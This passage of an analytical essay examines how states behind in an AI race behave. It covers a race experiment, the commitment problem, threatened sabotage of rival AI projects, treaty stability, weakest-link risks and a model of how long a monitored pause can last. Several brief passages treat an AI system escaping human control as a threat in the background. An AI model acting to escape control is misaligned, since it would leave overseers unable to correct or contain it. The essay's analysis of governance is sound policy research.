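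Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Some of the logic carries over, particularly the finding that the same rivals can either race or hold back depending on what each expects. States would count deaths and destruction as well as lost profits, which would make restraint more attractive. But the model has no finish line, so a firm that falls behind earns less but can catch up later, whereas a government may fear that its rival will use a temporary lead to dominate it for good.

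The condition that α is larger than β means that both firms profit when both advance. In a purely military competition, a rival's gain might cancel out one's own, so that β is almost as large as α. The lower threshold would then be close to zero while the upper one stayed the same, so most such races would fall in the middle region, where mutual restraint is possible but depends on trust.

In these models, how dangerous a racing laggard is depends largely on the source of the risk. If only systems beyond the current frontier can cause a disaster, a laggard copying what the leader has already made safe adds no risk until it catches up. But if each developer has to learn for itself how to handle the technology, the laggard may be more dangerous than the leader. AI probably has both kinds of risk. Loss of control seems most likely with the most capable systems, but a system that could help someone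 make a biological weapon is still dangerous when better ones exist elsewhere.

### An experiment with 338 people

All of these models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They put 338 participants into pairs and had them choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round of a race. A Safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step. An Unsafe choice moved them forward by 1.5 and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

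Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. That chance was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback after winning. The setback harmed only that player.

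Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was higher, and players' general attitudes to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players in the 60 and 90 per cent groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and a separate test of risk attitudes did not predict who chose it.

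The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis that the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. They estimated how a player's choice depended on the previous round and on how many steps ahead or behind the player was. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26 per cent in the model that took account of the player's first move (*p* = 0.048). Without the first move, the reduction was about 21 per cent and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). This is weak evidence because the result only just passes the usual 0.05 threshold in one model and misses it in the other, especially since nobody had predicted it.

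The effect also seems to depend on the player's previous choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates together imply that a lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely, not less. So even for the people in this experiment, it is too strong to say that falling behind drives unsafe development.

There was stronger evidence that players responded to each other. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a significant result in both versions. This response makes the effect of position harder to interpret, because players usually fall behind when their opponents choose Unsafe more often than they do. The analysis is meant to separate the two influences, but the experimenters did not randomly assign players to be behind, and a player's position depended partly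 on that player's own earlier choices.

The experiment shows that many people will take a large risk in a race even when they have no quarrel with their opponent. Players often chose Unsafe in all three groups, including the one where the risk could reach 90 per cent. The experiment also gives some support to the idea that people's restraint depends on their rival's, as in the assurance game.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about governments. A participant decides alone and within minutes, for a modest payment, while a government has advisers, rival ministries and years to change course. Officials may be more careful than the participants because the stakes are much higher, or less careful because other people will bear most of the harm. The experiment can't show which, and it leaves out the shared disaster that, in the models, makes the laggard's risk-taking a problem for everyone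 else. A closer test would randomly assign some players to be behind and make one player's setback hurt both.

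## When a loss of relative power leads to attack or sabotage

In most race models, a laggard can hurry, wait or give up. A real state could also attack the leader or sabotage its work. A laggard that is too far behind to race has little reason to neglect safety, but it may have the strongest reason to attack.

### The commitment problem

War is costly, so two governments that could foresee its result would normally both be better off agreeing to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to agree. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that would suit both sides fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and no court can force it to comply.

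Suppose two equally strong states dispute a territory that yields 1 a year for ten years, and one of them is about to become much stronger. If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.5 chance of winning the territory, and the war costs each side 1. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 0.1. A war would then bring it only 0.1 × 10 = 1 before the cost, so the rising state never needs to offer it more than 1 in total. The declining state therefore does better to fight now, for an expected 4, than to wait for at most 1.

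If the rising state could bind itself to give the declining one 0.45 a year, the declining state would get 4.5 and the rising one 5.5. Both would prefer this to war, which would give each of them 4. But once the rising state is strong, it can cut the amount to 0.1, and the declining state can do nothing about it. Even if the rising state's current government intends to keep the promise, a later one may not.

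Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause the problem. If the declining state's chance of winning falls by only 0.05 a year, it takes eight years to drop from 0.5 to 0.1. The rising state can then give it the whole first year's prize, worth 1, and fighting a year later would still be worth 0.45 × 9 − 1 = 3.05 to the declining state. The total of 4.05 is slightly more than it would get by fighting at once, and waiting remains the better choice in later years too. The same loss of power can therefore cause a war if it is sudden but not if it is gradual.

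### Threatened sabotage of AI projects

If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, power could shift much faster than it does through ordinary economic growth. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They argue that rivals would sabotage such a project rather than let it succeed, and that fear of sabotage could stop any state from trying to dominate the others. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may end up in this situation by default, with responses ranging from covert interference to the destruction of data centres.

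A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's project has to act before the project succeeds, so it must judge how close the project is. Nuclear retaliation doesn't require that kind of judgment because it follows an attack, which is hard to miss.

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025) is less hopeful that threats would be enough. It assumes that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. If laggards can see this happening, or if progress is predictable enough for them to foresee it, they realise that their position will only get worse, so they attack the leader's research programme and start a war between superpowers. If nobody stops the research, the dangers are domination by one state and loss of control of the AI.

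Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a state can race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, do not know about the project, or believe they can still win. A close race may therefore carry less risk of war than one that rivals think they have lost, even though it encourages corner-cutting. Karl Mueller similarly suggests, in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that China's leaders might let the United States develop the technology first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. In that case, an attack would be against their interests.

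Whether such threats would keep the peace also depends on what each side thinks it has to lose. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better to sabotage the other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. The rivalry gets worse when the model includes powerful new weapons or the chance of a first strike. Cooperation becomes possible when it includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as the spread of dangerous AI.

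### Would a laggard know when to attack?

The worked example assumes that the declining state is certain of its decline. Now let *q* be the probability that the rising state will gain its advantage, and *c* the cost of war to the declining state. If the advantage never comes, the two states go on sharing the prize equally and the declining state gets 5. Waiting is then worth 5 − 4*q* on average and fighting is worth 5 − *c*, so it attacks only if

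*q* > *c*/4

At a cost of 1, the state attacks if it thinks the shift is more than 25 per cent likely. At a cost of 3, the threshold is 75 per cent, and above a cost of 4 it never attacks.

A state that is behind in AI would find *q* hard to estimate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of them are imprecise. Governments are also unlikely to agree on what should trigger a response. The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines for automated research would work, and even supporters saw problems. One said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. A government might therefore cross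 a rival's red line without knowing it, or stay just short of the line while doing the work the rival fears.

*Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage or war will slow a government down only if that government believes the risk is substantial. For that, it mostly has to believe that its rivals see advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such deterrence to be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving.

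Critics also doubt that a lead in AI would last long enough to matter. Some of those cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would soon erase it. In the example, a state that is weak for one year and then recovers loses at most 0.4, the difference between half of that year's prize and a tenth of it. That is less than the 1 it would lose by going to war. Epoch AI's finding that open-weight models were four months behind in May 2026 suggests that AI leads have been short so far, but a leader might do lasting harm to its rivals even in a few months.

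Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, doubts that the shift would happen between nuclear powers. In his paper for the RAND collection, he argues that advanced AI would not make it safe to invade a country that can still destroy some of the invader's cities. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of South Korea, China and the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of its enemy's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads, with no chance to rehearse. If that took 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, the whole attack would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. The defender could also add decoys or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country.

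This seems the strongest objection, because it removes the sudden loss of power that the argument for attacking depends on. But it applies only to states with nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike, and only if leaders believe it. Mueller warns that fear of an imminent breakthrough could cause an attack even if the breakthrough is technically impossible.

Nuclear weapons also make attacking more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they say either might accept the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make war less likely.

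Sabotage can be worthwhile at a much lower chance of success than war. If an attempt would set a state back 0.2 and success would prevent the whole loss of 4, it is worth trying at any chance of success above 5 per cent. Mueller notes that attacks that require few resources are hard to deter by making them likely to fail, and that threats of punishment do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain unidentified. A state tempted to act because it is falling behind is therefore more likely to turn to covert interference than to open war, though a discovered attempt could start a war.

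### The record of attacks on weapons programmes

States have considered preventive attacks on nuclear programmes more often than they have carried them out. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating, because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make a bomb. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that the attack turned a hesitant programme into a determined and secret one. Iraq hired thousands more people and worked on enriching uranium until the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed. Israel's 2007 strike on a reactor in Syria worked better for Israel, since Syria is not known to have rebuilt it.

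Iran shows the limits of both sabotage and bombing. A computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its scientists, and the United States joined in nine days later. The strikes did heavy damage and set the programme back, but the attackers then knew less about what was left of it, because Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors. The inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

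These cases support the logic of the commitment problem, since in each a state struck early because it feared a stronger enemy later. But they are poor evidence that laggards attack leaders, because Israel and the United States already had nuclear weapons and attacked countries that had none. The "declining" state in Fearon's sense was the one that was ahead and stood to lose its advantage. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), found that governments were more likely to attack or consider attacking a country's nuclear programme if they had recently fought that country, if it was highly autocratic and if its foreign policy differed sharply from theirs. An isolated dictatorship that tries to catch up may therefore be more likely to suffer a preventive attack than to launch one. The same could happen in AI, where a leader might strike to keep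 its lead, as Mueller notes.

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is a better example of a laggard striking a leader. Japan's navy was about 70 per cent the size of the American one, and its planners expected that figure to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944 because of American shipbuilding. The United States had also cut off the oil on which Japan's fleet depended, in response to Japanese expansion in China and Indochina. Japan's leaders knew that they would probably lose a long war, but they preferred a gamble to certain decline. The embargo sped up that decline, so excluding a rival can itself create pressure to attack. American controls on chip exports to China could have a similar effect if China's leaders concluded from them that they could never catch up, although China is far less dependent on those chips than Japan was on oil.

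The Soviet Union of the 1980s is the best counterexample. A declassified American intelligence review from 1990 described a KGB computer model that scored Soviet power relative to a US score of 100. The KGB considered a score of 60 adequate and anything below 40 dangerously inferior, and by 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. The Soviet Union could have attacked with its thousands of nuclear weapons, but it did not, and its power collapsed within a few years without a war between the two sides. Its arsenal protected it from invasion however far its economy fell behind, which fits Fearon's view of nuclear weapons.

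### Laggards that can strike, and the effect of isolation

Most states that are behind in AI have no means of attacking a leader. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* concludes that middle powers could neither compete in a race for superintelligence nor force a superpower to stop, so their main option would be to side with one superpower and hope that it wins. Countries such as Laos and Paraguay have even less influence. The danger of open attack comes from the few states that are behind in AI but have missiles or large conventional forces, above all China and Russia. Some other states could carry out sabotage, which requires fewer resources. North Korea has stolen billions through hacking, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, so a poor and closed country can do damage far beyond its borders. Judging the danger from a state therefore requires knowing what weapons it has and what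 it expects to lose, as well as how far behind it is in AI.

Isolation can make a strike more likely because it removes ways for governments to judge each other's intentions, such as embassies, trade, scientific exchanges and inspections. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by making its rivals more confident that it would not use superior AI to crush them. In the example, credible restraint lowers the loss the laggard expects from waiting. But a closed state has few ways to check such assurances, and its secrecy makes its own assurances hard to believe.

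Information about capabilities can also make an attack more likely. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* predicts that a laggard has more reason to attack if it learns that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Isolation might keep the laggard from finding out in time. Kreps, in the RAND collection, argues instead that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got. Which view is right depends on what openness would reveal. Openness reassures a nervous laggard if leads are small or Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, but if a decisive lead is real, the laggard must also be able to see that the leader has limited what it can do with that lead.

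Iraq's isolation contributed to a war over weapons that it no longer had. Inspectors left in 1998, and for almost four years outsiders could learn little about its programmes. Saddam Hussein later told his American interrogator that he had kept inspectors out because he did not want to look weak to Iran. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but this better information did not stop the United States from invading in March 2003.

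Better information helped in the Soviet case. In the early 1980s the KGB ordered its officers abroad to watch for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, including lights left on at night in government buildings. Historians disagree about how close this fear came to causing a war. Much of what Western governments knew about the Soviet alarm came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. Ronald Reagan was surprised to learn that Soviet leaders might really be afraid of an American attack, and in January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech.

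## Why states stay outside agreements, and which outsiders matter

Economists usually explain why states stay outside a safety agreement by free-riding, in which an outsider benefits from the members' efforts without contributing. Most outsiders are not planning sabotage or war. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines how far states can cooperate when no third party can enforce a treaty. Such a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

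### Ten identical states

Suppose that ten identical states each decide whether to restrain a dangerous activity. Each state that does so lowers its own payoff by 3.5 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. A state that acted alone would lose 2.5, so without an agreement no state does it and each gets 0. If all ten did it, each would get 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

In Barrett's theory, states first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then decide together whether to restrain themselves, while each outsider decides for itself. With *k* members, restraint is worth *k* − 3.5 to each member, so they restrain themselves only if there are at least four of them. Outsiders don't restrain themselves and gain *k* from the members' restraint.

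| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (no restraint) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 |

An agreement among four states is stable. If one of the four left, the remaining three would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. A fifth state has no reason to join, since it would get 1.5 instead of 4. In any larger agreement, a member gains 2.5 by leaving. With four members, the ten states together get 26 out of a possible 65, and each member would rather be one of the six outsiders.

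The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of what a state gives up by restraining itself to the benefit its restraint gives each state. The less each member gives up, therefore, the smaller the agreement. With ten states and a benefit of 1, only two join if each member gives up 1.5, although full participation would leave every state 8.5 better off. If each gives up 9.5, all ten join and gain just 0.5 each. Barrett (1998) found in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that three countries are too many to sustain cooperation on some problems, while 200 are few enough on others. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett argues that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the most benefit, because deterring free-riders then takes penalties so heavy that members would not carry them out.

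More detailed models of environmental treaties mostly give similar results. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review three decades of these models in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* and report that typically only two or three countries join. When states differ, larger agreements can last, but mainly by including countries that contribute little. Under other assumptions about costs, the stable agreement can be arbitrarily large, so the number four should not be taken literally.

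States may also look further ahead than the example assumes. Suppose each member of an eight-state agreement gets 4.5, and one of them expects its departure to set off others. The seven remaining members would each get 3.5, but any of them could get 4 by leaving if the agreement then shrank to four. More states would therefore leave, and the first to go would end up with 4 instead of 4.5. A state that foresees this stays, so an agreement of eight is also stable.

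The four-state agreement works because each member knows that its own departure would end it. States often lack such knowledge. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes experiments in which players paid to keep their group from crossing a danger threshold, beyond which everyone suffered large losses. Groups could coordinate well when they knew where the threshold was, but coordination collapsed when they did not, though players still paid more than when there was no threshold. Nobody knows at what capability an AI system would escape human control, so governments are in the same position as the players who did not know where the threshold was.

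States can free-ride even when all of them have joined a treaty. Barrett points out that every state may join a treaty that asks so little that none has a reason to stay out. The New Delhi declaration on AI, which has 91 signatories and no concrete commitments, seems to be an example. A state that stays out is not free-riding if it would gain nothing from the agreement. Penalties can make staying out less attractive (in the example, any penalty above 2.5 removes the gain from leaving). According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), an agreement between the leading AI states could also give others a powerful incentive to sign.

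### The fear of losing a lead

A free-rider would stay out of an agreement even if it were certain that everyone else would hold back, whereas a state worried about losing its technological lead might join if it were sure its rival would hold back too. This worry fits the largest AI powers better than free-riding does, because they say they fear the other side's progress.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". A month later, OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes both statements and calls the policy behind them the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules to gain speed. For this policy to make sense, the speed must produce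 a lasting lead, the rules must slow development substantially, and the lead must make the country safer than the rules would have.

Abiri argues against the idea of a lasting lead by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. If an advantage disappears that fast, a country that gave up its safety rules to get it has lost more than it gained. Abiri also expects the dangers to spread with the technology, so a country that races ahead will face rivals, and later small groups, with the same capabilities.

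The figures show that individual leads erode, but not that the leader loses first place. American companies were still months ahead in 2026 because they kept releasing better models as rivals caught up with the old ones. A government that opposes safety rules could reply that a country with such a short lead would lose it within months if it stopped advancing. Abiri's evidence therefore weakens the hope of permanent dominance more than it weakens the fear of being overtaken.

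Much then depends on how much rules slow a country down. Abiri cites research on environmental regulation, including a review that concluded the effects on competitiveness are generally small, and reports from companies that clear rules made development easier. This is good evidence about rules on testing, disclosure and liability, but not about a limit on how capable a model may be, because such a limit is meant to slow development.

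*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares several kinds of domestic rules in a model where a rival six months behind keeps racing. Gan borrows a scenario in which uncontrolled development is extremely dangerous, so the comparisons matter more than the percentages.

| Rule in the leading country | Chance of global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None, both countries race | 80% |
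| A ceiling on monthly risk | 97% |
| Researchers may use only older AI models | 87% |
| A quarter of computing power goes to safety, taken from customers | 57% |
| 5% goes to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% |

The first two rules make the leader safer but the world more dangerous, because they slow the leader late in the process, when systems are most powerful, and let the careless rival catch up. Moving computing power from customers to safety research does not slow the leader. So a country can adopt some safety rules without waiting for its rivals, but it has reason to refuse others unless its rivals accept the same limits. These results also assume that the race and the danger end as soon as one country finishes.

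*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues that a state unsure whether it will win a technology race favours rules that limit the harm to losers. As it grows more confident of winning, it wants fewer rules, or rules that keep others out. The United States fits this description, since it opposes global regulation of AI while restricting the chips that China can buy.

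### Inspection, domestic politics and lack of means

Some governments would accept a limit but not the inspections needed to enforce it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly inspects regional powers and that great powers have not accepted inspections as invasive. A partial exception is the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, under which American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Missiles still work after inspectors count them, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once the other side has seen it. An AI company's computers may hold such weapons alongside the models that inspectors want to check.

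Without inspection, states would have to trust each other, and rivals do not. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement by how much the first state to break it would improve its chance of winning the race. A verified agreement does well by this test even if states can leave it suddenly, because a state that cheated would struggle to build a large lead. But the technology for verifying limits on AI is not ready. Fudenberg and Koh report that in 2026 more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back international work on tools for slowing AI development.

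Domestic politics can take a state out of an agreement even if its interests have not changed. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and the United States left the Paris Agreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2023 order that required American companies building powerful AI models to share safety details with the government, an oversight that ended when a new administration took office. Other governments have to consider the risk that a successor will abandon a commitment before they make concessions in return for it. Abiri adds that companies that want to avoid oversight and politicians who like a simple story about a race both benefit from the belief that rules make a country lose its lead. That would explain why the belief persists, but it does not show that the belief is false.

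A state's lack of means is easier to document than its motives. In 2022 the founders of a biosecurity organisation reported that 94 per cent of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A government with no agency for this work could sign an agreement on dangerous pathogens but could hardly carry it out. Poverty cannot be the whole explanation, because only about a dozen countries had such oversight, which means that most rich countries lacked it too.

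### When one outsider is enough

How much harm one outsider does depends on how states' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983. Under total effort, safety depends on the sum of all states' efforts, as in the ten-state example. Under the weakest-link rule, it depends on the least careful state. Under the best-shot rule, it depends on the largest single effort.

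To compare the rules, suppose there are ten states, that taking part still lowers each one's payoff by 3.5, and that full safety raises it by 10. If all ten take part, each gets 6.5 under every rule. The table shows what happens if one stays out.

| Rule | The outsider gets | Each of the other nine gets |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 9 | 5.5 |
| Weakest link | 0 | −3.5 |
| Best shot | 10 | 6.5 |

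A single outsider ruins a weakest-link effort but also loses 6.5 itself, so ten identical states would be playing an assurance game and have no reason to free-ride. The danger comes from a state that differs from the rest because it cannot contribute, does not believe in the risk or has some stronger reason to refuse. Under the best-shot rule, one state would gain by doing the job alone, and the others can argue only about who bears the burden.

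Few real problems fit one rule exactly. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, study less strict versions in which every effort matters but the smallest counts most (weaker-link) or the largest does (better-shot). Their examples include dikes, atmospheric monitoring and the control of computer viruses.

**Eradicating a disease** is a weakest-link problem, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others once they stop vaccinating. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and in 2021 a child in Malawi caught a strain of wild polio that had come from Pakistan. Neither Somalia nor Malawi had refused to cooperate. Other states can often strengthen the weakest link themselves by sending vaccine, money and staff. Keeping a disease under control without eradicating it depends more on total effort, since every vaccinated person reduces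 its spread. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* therefore applies the theory of environmental treaties to vaccination. In that theory, the members of an agreement do more when another country joins and less when one leaves, which rewards joining and punishes leaving.

**Limiting nuclear arsenals** is mostly a total-effort problem if the aim is to reduce the damage of the worst possible war. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the world had about 12,200 warheads at the start of 2025, of which the United States and Russia held roughly nine-tenths and North Korea held about 50, or about 0.4 per cent. Deep cuts by the United States and Russia would greatly reduce the possible destruction even if North Korea kept every warhead. Preventing any nuclear attack is closer to a weakest-link problem, because one small arsenal is enough to destroy a city and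 could draw larger powers into a war.

**Preventing loss of control of AI** looks like a weakest-link problem among the states that can build a system able to copy itself and spread. If one of them loses control of such a system, caution in other states may not contain it. States that cannot build one have no effect on this risk, so the relevant group is much smaller than the membership of the United Nations.

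Treating AI safety as a weakest-link problem seems a safer basis for policy than treating it as a best-shot problem, in which the first country to build a powerful and safe system could use it to protect everyone. The best-shot view requires that the first country's system be safe, that it arrive before anyone else has an accident, and that the country be able and willing to stop other states' projects. In Gan's model, when both countries pause for 24 months and then continue, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent if the first to finish ends the danger for both, but 79 per cent if the second country's project carries on with its own risks. Safety research does have some best-shot features, since a method that one country discovers and publishes can protect the rest.

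### What a distant laggard can still do

A state far behind in AI cannot yet build a system that might escape human control, so its refusal to sign an agreement about such systems has no immediate effect. Diplomats could reasonably concentrate on the few states that can build them. But others may do dangerous work on the territory of a state that cannot. In the early 2000s, a Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts for the network of A. Q. Khan, which was supplying Libya's secret nuclear programme. Malaysia was nowhere near building a bomb and had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty decades earlier, but its membership did not make up for its weak export controls. It had no comprehensive law on exports of this kind until 2010.

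An AI company could similarly move its most dangerous work to a country without rules. But it would need many advanced chips, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that their supply depends on very few firms. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Leading states can therefore deny a host country the equipment. Work on pathogens needs far less equipment, so a country without laboratory oversight is a more serious gap in biology than in frontier AI.

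A poor country may also be slow to notice a danger. The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea around December 2013, but laboratories did not identify the virus until March 2014. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, mostly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Low-income countries also have hardly any teams to respond to cyberattacks, and attackers can take over poorly defended machines in one country and use them against another.

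Falling costs also bring dangerous systems within reach of states behind the frontier. Suppose the first AI system able to cause a catastrophe costs $10 billion to build and the cost halves every year. A state or company with $100 million could build one in less than seven years. This lag helps the leaders only if they use it to prepare defences. It helps less if someone publishes the model, because a laggard can then run it without building its own.

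States far behind in technology therefore already matter for disease and cyberattacks, and will matter later for loss of control of AI. An agreement that limits only the most advanced AI could start without them, as long as it did not have to last forever.

### Catch-up time and the length of a pause

How long such an agreement can last depends on the strongest laggard outside it. Catch-up time is how long a laggard would take to draw level if the leader stood still. This differs from its present lag because part of its progress comes from copying, which slows as less remains to copy.

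In the simple version of Gan's model, the laggard's own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month, and copying closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the catch-up time is

(1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

Gan takes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Together, these figures imply that about four-fifths of the laggard's initial progress comes from copying. This share is inferred from the assumptions, not measured. If the gap doubled and everything else stayed the same, the formula would give a catch-up time of about 16 months, rather than double the original 12, because a larger gap leaves more to copy.

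In Gan's scenario, the leader can pause for up to 12 months without being overtaken by a laggard that stays outside the agreement and keeps racing. If the first country to finish ends the danger, a 12-month pause spent on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. The chance would be 27 per cent if both countries paused for that long, so the outsider makes little difference over one year. But if the laggard's project continues to completion and carries its own risks, the leader's pause achieves little, and the chance of catastrophe is still 94 per cent.

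A longer pause requires the laggard to join, and then each country has to worry that the other is cheating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes it doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year. A secret project that starts later can therefore catch up faster, even though the visible gap has not changed.

Monitoring has to deter such a project. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1 from an open race. If cheating is discovered in time, the countries return to the open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of this reaches about 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. Using Gan's figures, the monitoring needed to reach that chance costs each country about 10.3 divided by the catch-up time in months, so it is more expensive when the catch-up time is shorter.

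| Months into the pause | Catch-up time of a secret project | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Once the value in the last column drops below 1, an open race becomes better than a monitored pause. This happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the start. A two-month delay in responding to a discovery shortens the limit to 10.9 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the limit rises to 25.5 months.

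When rivals are closely matched, there is less time before the laggard catches up. A laggard six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader and no need to copy, would catch up in 4.4 months. At the standard price of monitoring, such countries could not begin a pause. A large lead therefore makes it easier for a leader to accept restraint, contrary to the fear that a leader must lose its lead by doing so.

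The direction of these effects is more believable than the dates. Gan invented the values that governments place on survival and control, because no evidence exists for them, and assumed that the laggard has a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrinks as computing power grows, the limit could fall from 18.9 to 12.4 months. The model also treats a temporary loss of the lead as decisive, although the original leader would still finish first in Gan's own scenario. If the agreement game uses the scenario's risks instead of the invented ones, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a renewed race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart it even after catching the laggard cheating, and a laggard that knew this would have no reason to fear being caught.

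## Non-parties to the nuclear, chemical, biological, ozone and health agreements

For more than fifty years, governments have dealt with states outside their agreements on weapons, pollution and disease. Their experience provides evidence about why states stay out, whether those states fall behind in technology, how they affect the risk that members share, and what leads them to join.

### Nuclear weapons

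The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons in return for a promise to pursue disarmament. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons, accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency and can expect help with nuclear energy. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* gives the number of states that have joined as 191. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* gives 190 if North Korea's withdrawal is counted, and lists India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan as the states outside the treaty.

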